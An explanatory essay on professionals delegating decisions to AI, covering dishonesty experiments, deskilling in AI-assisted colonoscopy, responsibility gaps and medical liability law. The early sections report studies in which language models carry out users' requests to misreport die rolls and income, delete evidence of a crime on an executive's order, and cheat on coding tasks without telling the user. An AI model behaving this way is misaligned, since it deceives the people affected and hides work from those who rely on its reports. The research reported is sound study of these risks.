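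The researchers also tried a task closer to everyday life, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26 per cent of the fully dishonest requests, and GPT-4 followed 61 per cent.

In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The difference was small in the tax task, where they wanted human agents to declare 85 per cent of their income on average and machines 83 per cent. The greater danger of a machine delegate, at least when people write to it in ordinary language, is therefore that it complies with requests to cheat more often than a human does. Of a hundred people who want a delegate to lie about the dice, 58 would fail with a human and seven with GPT-4.

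Human agents also refused when given instructions written for machines, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. Having to do the lying themselves probably mattered more. A junior doctor whose senior asks her to inflate a bill would have to live with having done it, and her reluctance protects him from acting on his worse ideas.

Most warnings helped only a little. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness changed GPT-4's behaviour, but three other models still complied with dishonest requests in most cases. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the user's message, told the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Rahwan points out that a user who means to cheat is unlikely to add it. An employer could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but would need to know beforehand which lie to forbid.

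### Are newer models more likely to refuse?

All four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are out of date. Later tests show how much models differ, but they used different tasks, so they cannot show whether the 93 per cent figure has risen or fallen.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models in January 2026 on a fictional scenario, running it ten times with each model. The model monitored staff messages at a bank, with orders to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee who had found evidence of fraud wrote that he was trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model that he had dealt with the man "permanently" and asked it to delete the man's messages. Four models never deleted anything, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time. Ten of the other twelve deleted messages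 in at least seven of the ten runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four models that always refused, yet it had complied with 98 per cent of the fully dishonest die-roll requests. A model that won't cover up a violent crime may still tell a small lie for money. Professional dishonesty is usually closer to the small lie, as when a doctor overstates a symptom so that an insurer will pay for a scan. Tests with dramatic crimes are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in ordinary professional work.

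Models can also cheat when nobody has asked them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports tests from September and October 2026 in which models worked on programming tasks they could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, but GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its 120 attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers put dilemmas to it in words. Among the three models whose reports were analysed, only 27 per cent of the attempts that involved cheating ended with a clear explanation of the problem to the user. A professional who delegates to such a model can pass on dishonest work without intending to or knowing it, so she needs to find out how the model behaves, because she can learn little from its stated principles.

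### Giving less through an AI

People can also use a delegate to be selfish without lying. Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which each participant had $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a code needed for payment. About 35 per cent did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others.

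Tontrup and Sprigman also found that people with a prosocial disposition, who usually care more about treating others fairly, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish people were. This counts against the possibility that the difference arose only because participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT and selfish people chose it more often. The result makes sense if ChatGPT eased prosocial people's guilt, because a person who feels no guilt about keeping the money has no reason to wait. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it.

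This result casts doubt on the idea that choosing conscientious people will solve the problem. It also suggests that telling professionals their software shares responsibility could do harm even if that were true.

Some effects of delegation also occur when the agent is human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose human agents to divide money for them. Participants tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell.

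The same paper found that delegating to a machine can make people behave better in a collective risk dilemma, where each member of a group decides how much to pay towards a shared target and all of them risk losing what they have kept if the group falls short. A plausible reason is that a person who sets a program's behaviour in advance can't later give in to the temptation to let others pay. In the dice experiments, by contrast, people gained money by lying and couldn't see anyone else losing any. Delegation seems to do most harm when the delegator gains from wrongdoing and the person who loses is out of sight.

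### Would professionals behave better?

We cannot infer from the dice experiments that 85 per cent of doctors would cheat if they could set goals for an AI agent. The participants were members of the public, recruited online, who could gain at most 25 cents by lying. Unlike doctors, they had no licence to lose and no client whose trust they would betray. Doctors also have nothing to gain from a dishonest result in many of their decisions.

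A code may help keep professionals honest. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that people lied less after committing themselves to an oath, but that commitment to another person made no difference. Most professions have a written code, and many ask new members to swear an oath or make a similar pledge. However, people in such experiments take the oath shortly before they have a chance to lie, while a surgeon may have taken hers thirty years ago.

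Professional identity can also make people less honest. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal reported in 2014 that employees of a large bank cheated more in a coin-tossing task after answering questions about their work. Rahwan and colleagues later found no such effect among bankers in other countries. The culture of a workplace may matter more than the occupation itself.

A professional code works best when the professional recognises that she is lying. A lawyer who makes up a precedent and types it into a brief knows that she is breaking a rule. If she asks an AI agent for the most persuasive brief it can write, she may never have to decide whether to make one up. The dial was so tempting because nobody had to spell out the lie, and this also makes a code harder to apply. The exact percentages therefore probably don't carry over to professionals, but vague goals may well have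 a similar effect on them, particularly in billing, sales and other work where the professional or her employer profits from the result.

### Moral skill needs practice

Even a professional who never cheats may lose something by delegating. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that technology could cause moral deskilling. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good character depends on moral skills, such as noticing what matters in a situation and judging how to respond to it.
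2. People acquire these skills by practising them repeatedly, in suitable conditions and with feedback.
3. Some technologies take over the situations in which people would have practised.
4. People who use them may therefore fail to develop moral skills, or lose the ones they had.

Vallor compared the loss of moral skill to what happened to machinists, whose craft lost its value when factories automated it. One of her examples was the use of robots to look after the old and the sick. Caring for a dependent person is exhausting, but many people learn patience and empathy by doing it. She did not think deskilling was inevitable, and she allowed that other technologies might strengthen moral skills.

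The argument builds on Aristotle's view that practical wisdom comes from experience, and it is most convincing when applied to people who are still learning. A young doctor who has always had a system to recommend treatment may seldom have asked frightened patients which risks they would rather take, and so may never have learned how poorly she handles that conversation. It is less obvious that an experienced doctor, who has had thousands of these conversations, would forget how to have them.

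Another difficulty is that professionals often get little feedback on their moral judgments. A doctor who misses a tumour may eventually hear about it, but if she misjudges what a patient wanted, he will often say nothing, and she may think the conversation went well. Practice without feedback can entrench bad habits, so some of the practice lost to delegation may not have been teaching much. The lack of feedback would also make a decline in moral skill hard to detect, and researchers have instead studied skills that are easier to measure.

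### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and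 they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to the system's help become less motivated and less focused when it is off. This would be a lasting form of automation bias, in which people look less carefully even when the system gives them no output to accept. The researchers also note that the study was observational and that several other things changed at the same time.

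The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382 in the period after, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

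The patients had also changed by the later period. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for both differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still suspects that other differences between the patients played a part, and notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had initially been highest, as would be expected if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance.

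The results *with* AI add to these doubts. In the later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also less than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But if AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, a lower rate with it suggests that the patients or the workload had changed as well.

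It is also unclear how much harm the decline did. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These results aren't evidence of harm, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

### What later studies found

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI system, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

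| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI even while they had it, which may mean that they gave it little attention and never came to rely on it.

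Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results and the Polish ones may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors may look less carefully while they are often using AI, and recover once they stop.

A Japanese study makes this less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it during the same period. Their detection rate in the rooms without AI did not fall over three years. Doctors who started with high rates improved there, although they might have done so anyway with three more years of practice.

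*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence now weighs against a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists, though a temporary loss of attention remains possible.

Whether such a loss would matter depends on how often doctors work without the system. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at sites that got AI and fell slightly at the others. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises detection by four percentage points when it is on, and that having used it lowers doctors' detection by six points when it is off, as the Polish figures suggest at face value. A hospital's overall detection rate would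 then be higher than if it never used AI only if it used AI in more than 60 per cent of examinations.

### Does delegating free attention for harder judgements?

The strongest argument for delegation is that professionals have limited attention. A doctor who does not have to calculate doses or search for test results can spend that time asking her patient what he is afraid of. If she does, delegating routine work would give her more practice in the judgements Vallor cares about.

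Colonoscopy is a poor test of the idea that delegating frees a professional's attention, because the AI does not take any work away. The doctor still has to examine the whole bowel, and now has to deal with the AI's alarms as well. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that the effect on attention varied with experience. Early-career doctors welcomed the additional check and did not feel overloaded. Mid-career doctors learned to ignore false alarms. Late-career doctors found the alarms tiring and distracting, and most of them stopped using the system. With so few interviews, these are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a machine can take up an expert's attention instead of freeing it.

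A system that writes up notes or checks doses would be a fairer test, since it removes a whole task. But the time it saves may not go to harder judgements. If the clinic uses that time to book four more patients an hour, the doctor will have less time to think about each one than before. So whoever sets her schedule partly determines whether delegation frees her attention.

Delegation poses a further problem for trainees, who usually learn to make hard judgements by first making easy ones. A trainee who has treated two hundred ordinary chest infections is more likely to notice when the next one isn't ordinary. If a system handles the ordinary cases, she will be less prepared for the difficult ones. But a good system may also teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors who trained with AI and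 doctors who trained without it, and reports that AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

Calafiore reports that an editorial accompanying the study of veterans' hospitals is less hopeful. It warns that AI may become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is taken away. Until then, her supervisors would have no reason to worry, because her results with the system would look good.

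## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong

When a delegated decision harms someone, people usually look for a person to blame. Some philosophers argue that if the delegate was a machine that learns, there may be nobody who deserves it. Other writers worry that institutions will blame someone anyway, most likely whoever was closest to the machine.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

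The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. It refers to a harmful outcome caused by a machine for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce his argument to its essentials. With the added assumption that the machine cannot be responsible either, it goes as follows:

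1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if people can predict and control the machine well enough.
2. Some machines keep learning while they are in use, and nobody can sufficiently predict or control everything they do.
3. The machines themselves cannot be responsible.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines, so he expected that it would have to face the gap. His argument concerns the errors that remain when everyone has done their job, so it does not excuse a maker who skips the tests or a user who ignores the manual.

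Many medical systems stop learning before they go on sale, but they raise a similar problem because nobody can see how they work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a Google system that learned to find breast cancer from 91,000 mammograms with known diagnoses. It missed fewer cancers than American radiologists and raised fewer false alarms. Its developers could measure how often it was wrong but could not explain why it labelled a particular mammogram as it did.

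For people who think that foreseeing a general kind of harm is enough for blame, the argument fails at its first step, because the maker knows the system's error rate. But they need to add that foreseeing a harm makes a person culpable only if it was wrong to run the risk, because surgeons also know that a few of their patients will die, and nobody blames them for operating when surgery is the best option.

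In his 2007 version of the argument, Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may, for instance, have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible for this war crime and rules out each candidate.

The programmers may have been negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk when it used the aircraft. Also, the more a machine decides for itself, the less its decisions reflect what its programmers told it to do. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who aren't blamed for what their children do after leaving home.

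Armies hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chose its own target. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commanding officer who sent it out for a choice he could not control. That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because it cannot suffer punishment.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The least convincing part of his argument is his case against blaming the officer who deploys the weapon. An officer who sends out an autonomous aircraft knowing that it may attack surrendering soldiers, and that nobody can predict when, is reckless, as Köhler argued about armed robots in general. A doctor who uses a thoroughly tested diagnostic system isn't reckless, so medicine is a better place to look for harms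 for which nobody is responsible.

### The radiologist who deferred

Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a patient's tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which is more accurate than he is, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and by the time anyone finds out, it is too late to save the patient. Without the system, he would have stood by his own diagnosis.

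The doctor could have recommended the biopsy despite the system's disagreement. Lang and colleagues ask what anyone could have expected of him, since he knew the system was more accurate and could not find out why it disagreed. Suppose half the tumours he sees are malignant, he correctly classifies 85 per cent of malignant tumours and 85 per cent of benign ones, and his mistakes are independent of the system's. The table shows how likely a tumour is to be malignant when he classifies it as malignant and the system does not.

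| Share of tumours the system classifies correctly | Chance that this tumour is malignant |
|---|---|
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.6% |

American radiologists generally recommend a breast biopsy once the chance of cancer exceeds 2 per cent. By that standard, the cases in the first two rows warrant a biopsy, even though the system is much more likely to be right than the radiologist. The radiologist asked whether he or the system was more accurate, when he should have asked how large a risk of cancer remained. Lang and colleagues doubt that a second radiologist is a lasting solution to such disagreements, because people tend to share the same biases. That is a good objection to relying on another opinion, but it doesn't apply to a biopsy, which tests the tissue itself.

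In the case as they describe it, the radiologist may well be culpable, so there may be no responsibility gap. The case is a better test if deferring to the system was the right choice. Suppose that the system is 99.9 per cent accurate, that the tumour is deep in the lung, where a biopsy is risky, and that the radiologist considered both facts before he deferred, but the patient still died.

### What exactly is missing

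Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems, which have different causes and need different remedies.

| Gap | What is missing | The radiologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Missing if it was reasonable to defer |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affects | He can explain why he trusted the system, but not why it classified the tumour as benign |
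| Public accountability | An official or institution that can justify the decision to a public body | Missing if the hospital has no record of how it tested the system |
| Active responsibility | Someone who sees it as their duty to prevent such harm | Missing if the maker relies on doctors to catch errors and doctors rely on the maker's tests |

A hospital could close the last two gaps within months by keeping test records and putting someone in charge of monitoring errors. If it never does, its managers may be culpable for the omission. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for meaningful human control. The first two gaps are harder to close, and most of the philosophical dispute is about culpability.

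### Does anyone have to be to blame?

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that no such responsibility gap exists. In his view, holding someone responsible includes asking for reasons and demanding changes as well as blaming, and people can adapt these practices to new technology. The patient's family can ask the radiologist why he deferred and the hospital why it bought the system, and they can insist that the maker correct it. People can even treat the system itself as something to sanction and improve.

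This is a reasonable description of what a good hospital would do, but it doesn't explain whether anyone wronged the patient, which is probably what her family most wants to know. Retraining the system doesn't answer that question. If "sanctioning" a machine counts as holding it responsible, then "responsible" has lost much of its meaning, as "accountable" did when Floridi and Sanders applied it to software.

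Another way to deny the gap is to say that nobody did anything wrong. Lang and colleagues compare this to quality control, where a buyer may accept a batch of goods with up to 2.5 per cent defective. If a diagnostic system has passed its tests and following it is the standard of care, a doctor who does so meets that standard even when a patient dies. Alex London has added that doctors' judgement is often opaque too, and that they prescribe some drugs without knowing how the drugs work.

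Lang and colleagues object that this argument assumes that meeting the standard of care is morally good enough. They are right that a profession can have bad standards, as MacIntyre's railwayman shows. But if the standard is a good one, it is unclear what responsibility remains. A few patients react severely to a contrast dye that doctors have good reason to use, and hardly anyone thinks this leaves a gap in responsibility. The radiologist's case feels different because he had recognised the cancer and then changed his mind. That does not make him guilty, but it explains why he would probably feel guilty and why the family would look for someone to blame.

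### Blaming the choice to delegate

Ezio Di Nucci traces responsibility to whoever chose to delegate the task. If a hospital used software to allocate scarce treatment by a lottery weighted for fairness, its clinicians would be as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board with the same odds.

Lang and colleagues accept this about the lottery, where the clinicians have already decided to leave the matter to chance and the software only carries out the draw. The radiologist, however, was still trying to decide and used the system to work out what to believe. In real hospitals, many other people also contribute to such a choice, from the committee that bought the system to the board that reviews difficult cases.

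A more basic difficulty is that tracing does not explain how a good choice could make anyone culpable. On the figures above, the radiologist alone would miss 150 of every thousand malignant tumours, and the system would miss one. If this patient's death is traceable to the choice to use the system, so are 149 more correct diagnoses per thousand tumours. The people who made that choice are answerable for it, in that they should be able to justify it, and they can. Tracing works much better against a hospital that bought a system without testing it, or that wanted to shift the blame for an unpopular policy onto a machine, which philosophers call "agency laundering".

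### Taking on responsibility that nobody has

People sometimes accept responsibility for things that were not their fault, as when a parent apologises to a neighbour for a window that a toddler broke and offers to pay for it. In a 2022 paper, Maximilian Kiener assumes that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether someone can fill one simply by saying they accept responsibility, just as people create permission by consenting.

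Kiener rejects an earlier proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He thinks people can instead make themselves answerable, even after the harm has occurred. By saying "I will answer for this", a radiologist would give a patient's family a right to an explanation from him that they might not have had before.

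Kiener's proposal gives the family someone to talk to without blaming the radiologist, who does not deserve blame. But the radiologist still doesn't know why the system made its mistake, so he would be promising an explanation he could only partly give. The proposal also doesn't cover cases where nobody volunteers. When someone does, it may be a junior doctor who finds it hard to refuse, while the executive who signed the contract stays away.

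Lang and colleagues want to avoid that by dividing the responsibility beforehand. They identify four tasks that become difficult when nobody understands how a system works:

| Task | Who should take it on |
|---|---|
| Anticipating where the system will err | The developers and their company |
| Explaining its recommendations to patients | The hospital and its clinicians |
| Answering for harm afterwards | The hospital and its clinicians |
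| Preventing the same error from recurring | The developers and their company |

People owe it partly to the victim to prevent the same harm from happening again. In 2012 a New York hospital discharged a twelve-year-old boy who then died of sepsis, and it responded with a new discharge policy and checklists. The changes would protect other children, but they were also a way of making amends to him and his family.

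Lang and colleagues argue that everyone involved knowingly chose an opaque system, and so accepted its responsibility gaps along with its benefits. They use Shlomo Cohen's term "forced supererogation" for the resulting position, in which taking responsibility is especially praiseworthy and failing to take it is wrong but not blameworthy.

That last combination is hard to make sense of, because if the family has no grounds to resent the hospital for refusing to take responsibility, it is unclear what the hospital has done wrong. Another problem is that Lang and colleagues infer the gaps from the fact that nobody can do the tasks. Nobody can explain why the system misread this tumour, so nobody can have a duty to explain it, and assigning the task to the hospital doesn't make it possible. The proposal makes more sense if the hospital promises only what it can deliver, such as telling the family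 how it tested the system, and if the developer monitors errors and withdraws the system from use on kinds of tumour it often misreads. These would be ordinary duties that each organisation owes because it chose to use or sell the system, and failing in them would be blameworthy.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in which the wrong people took the blame, whereas philosophers had worried that nobody would. In a 2019 article, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

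One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the controls had signalled the valve to close. Misled about how much water the reactor held, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Early accounts stressed operator error. The presidential commission that investigated agreed that the operators had made serious mistakes, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room.

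The operators had the authority to control the reactor but not the information they needed to do so. The doctor in the clinic is in a similar position when her screen shows "record checked" but the system has skipped the patient's scanned letters. She is worse off than the operators in that she signed the order herself, but she has the advantage of being able to ask the patient about allergies.

A person can also be a moral crumple zone and still be at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually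 works. Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but if there was an injustice, it was that nobody was held criminally responsible for giving her a task that people are known to do badly.

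The idea applies to professionals who have to defend results they didn't produce, such as Australia's aged-care assessors. The problem is subtler in medicine, where Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in a 2025 commentary in *JAMA Health Forum* that doctors face a "superhuman" expectation to know exactly when to trust an AI system and when to overrule it. Doctors can miss the system's errors by trusting it too much or lose its benefits by trusting it too little, and it is easy to say which mistake they made after a patient has been harmed.

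Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps both arise when the people around a machine have little control over it. If blame requires control, as Matthias assumed, it is unfair to blame whoever was nearest the machine. His argument is therefore a useful defence for workers as well as a convenient one for companies.

### What mock jurors decide

A 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer examined how ordinary people assign liability when a doctor has followed or overridden an AI system. In the study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. The AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every story.

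Participants judged the doctor more leniently if she accepted the system's advice to provide standard care. Rejecting unusual advice and providing standard care instead did not give her similar protection. Legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, but these results suggest that jurors might not discourage it.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that he had worked without AI, some that an AI system had missed it too, and some that the system had found it. The table shows the share who thought he had failed in his duty of care.

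| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The system also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The system had found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants sided against a radiologist who overrode a correct system considerably more often than against one who had no system. Having a system that agreed with him made no statistically clear difference compared with working alone, so the AI could hurt his defence more than help it. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided against a radiologist who had dismissed an alarm fell from 73 to 49 per cent when participants were told how many of the system's alarms were false. Disclosing how often the system was wrong had a smaller effect in the cancer case.

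These verdicts would give radiologists a reason to act on every alarm. Suppose a system flags 100 scans and only five show disease. A careful radiologist could spare many of the other 95 patients a further test. But if she dismisses one of the five by mistake, jurors will treat her more harshly than if the hospital had no such system. A needless test is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so her safest course is to order all 100 tests. The hospital then loses the independent judgement it kept her for.

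The deferring radiologist's case is closest to the first row of the table, because the system also missed the tumour. But participants in that condition were not told that he had suspected cancer and changed his mind. A real jury that learned this might well be harsher, since it would show that he could have caught the tumour. This gives radiologists another bad incentive, to avoid recording a first impression before they see the machine's output. Recording one plausibly protects against automation bias, but it also creates evidence that a plaintiff can use whenever the radiologist defers and is wrong.

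Participants in both experiments answered alone and online, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or other jurors, and most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. The percentages therefore poorly predict how often doctors would lose. The differences between conditions are more informative, and doctors may act on what they expect a jury to do even if they never face one.

Doctors and the public also disagree about who should be liable. In a survey that Dhruv Khullar and colleagues published in 2021, 66 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of physicians thought the physician should be liable for an error in care delivered with AI. Thirty-three per cent of the public thought the vendor should be liable, compared with 44 per cent of physicians.

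### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a division of liability that would take some of this burden off doctors. Its framework, released on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*), gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In the AMA's view, it is unfair to make doctors the barrier between patients and a harmful system when they have no say in much of how companies develop it and hospitals deploy it. This argument resembles Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones.

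According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses typically require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues. A court might then find a developer liable for a badly designed system, but the hospital or medical practice that bought it would end up paying. The developer would have less reason to improve the system, and the patient would probably never know about the clause.

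As Nashville Medical News reports it, the AMA's older policy contains the more general principle that liability should lie with whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and to avert or reduce the harm. Anyone who requires doctors to use a system should bear all the liability that results from the requirement. Developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

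In the case of the man with the penicillin allergy, this principle is more useful than looking for one culprit, because the maker, the clinic and the doctor were each best placed to take a different precaution. It works less well in the radiologist's case, because no one could have known that the system would misread that particular tumour.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a specific product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible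 recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may be unable to verify what information the system used.

Much would depend on the words "as intended", since the maker usually decides what a product is for. If the maker instructs doctors to verify every recommendation against the full record, a doctor who misses an error has arguably not used the system as intended, and so loses the protection. Bettelheim and Owens mention a wrongful death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A law that protects doctors would have to define proper use by what a doctor can realistically do in the time she has, not by the maker's instructions.

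The AMA also wants physicians to stay in charge. It says the policies it adopted in June 2026 describe AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. A profession that insists on having the final say can't easily disclaim responsibility for it. A speaker on an AMA panel told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics. The two positions are compatible if doctors answer for what they can check and others answer for the rest. But an association of physicians has an interest in limiting what doctors answer for, and developers will want doctors to answer for more.

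If a law protected the doctor without making anyone else liable, the patient with the allergy would be worse off than he is now. Even if he could sue the maker, he might need expensive experts to prove what was wrong with its software. The AMA's proposals on insurance and disclosure therefore matter more to him than its proposal on physicians' liability.

### Who should pay for what an AI agent does

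Liability is harder to assign when software acts alone, because no doctor has approved the particular order. In a separate framework on AI agents, also from October 2026, the AMA says that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The framework includes four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensing.

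Courts have tended to reject the idea that an agent is responsible for itself. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim and Owens that courts across the United States are holding companies that design, train and deploy AI systems responsible for what those systems do.

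California has written part of this into law. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the most direct legal use of Matthias's argument. But defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault, so the law doesn't specify who pays when everyone was careful.

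Two American bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would shield developers from civil lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish certain information about how the products work. The professionals would remain responsible for checking the output. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would instead treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

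Lummis's approach makes sense when a professional can understand the published information and check the result, as a lawyer can check a citation. It makes much less sense for an opaque medical prediction, and little sense when an agent has sent the order before any professional has seen it. In such cases, it would make the doctor a moral crumple zone by law.

The European Union has chosen product liability. Its revised directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

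That would help the man with the allergy, since a prescribing system that silently skips part of the record is arguably defective. It might not help the radiologist's patient. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a system that gets 999 out of 1,000 tumours right may be as safe as anyone could expect.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have proposed treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions. A court would ask whether the program's conduct met an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible if it did not. This could solve the problem that software poses for non-delegable duties, which is that software cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. Prescribing penicillin to this man would fail the standard if a careful human doctor would not have done it.

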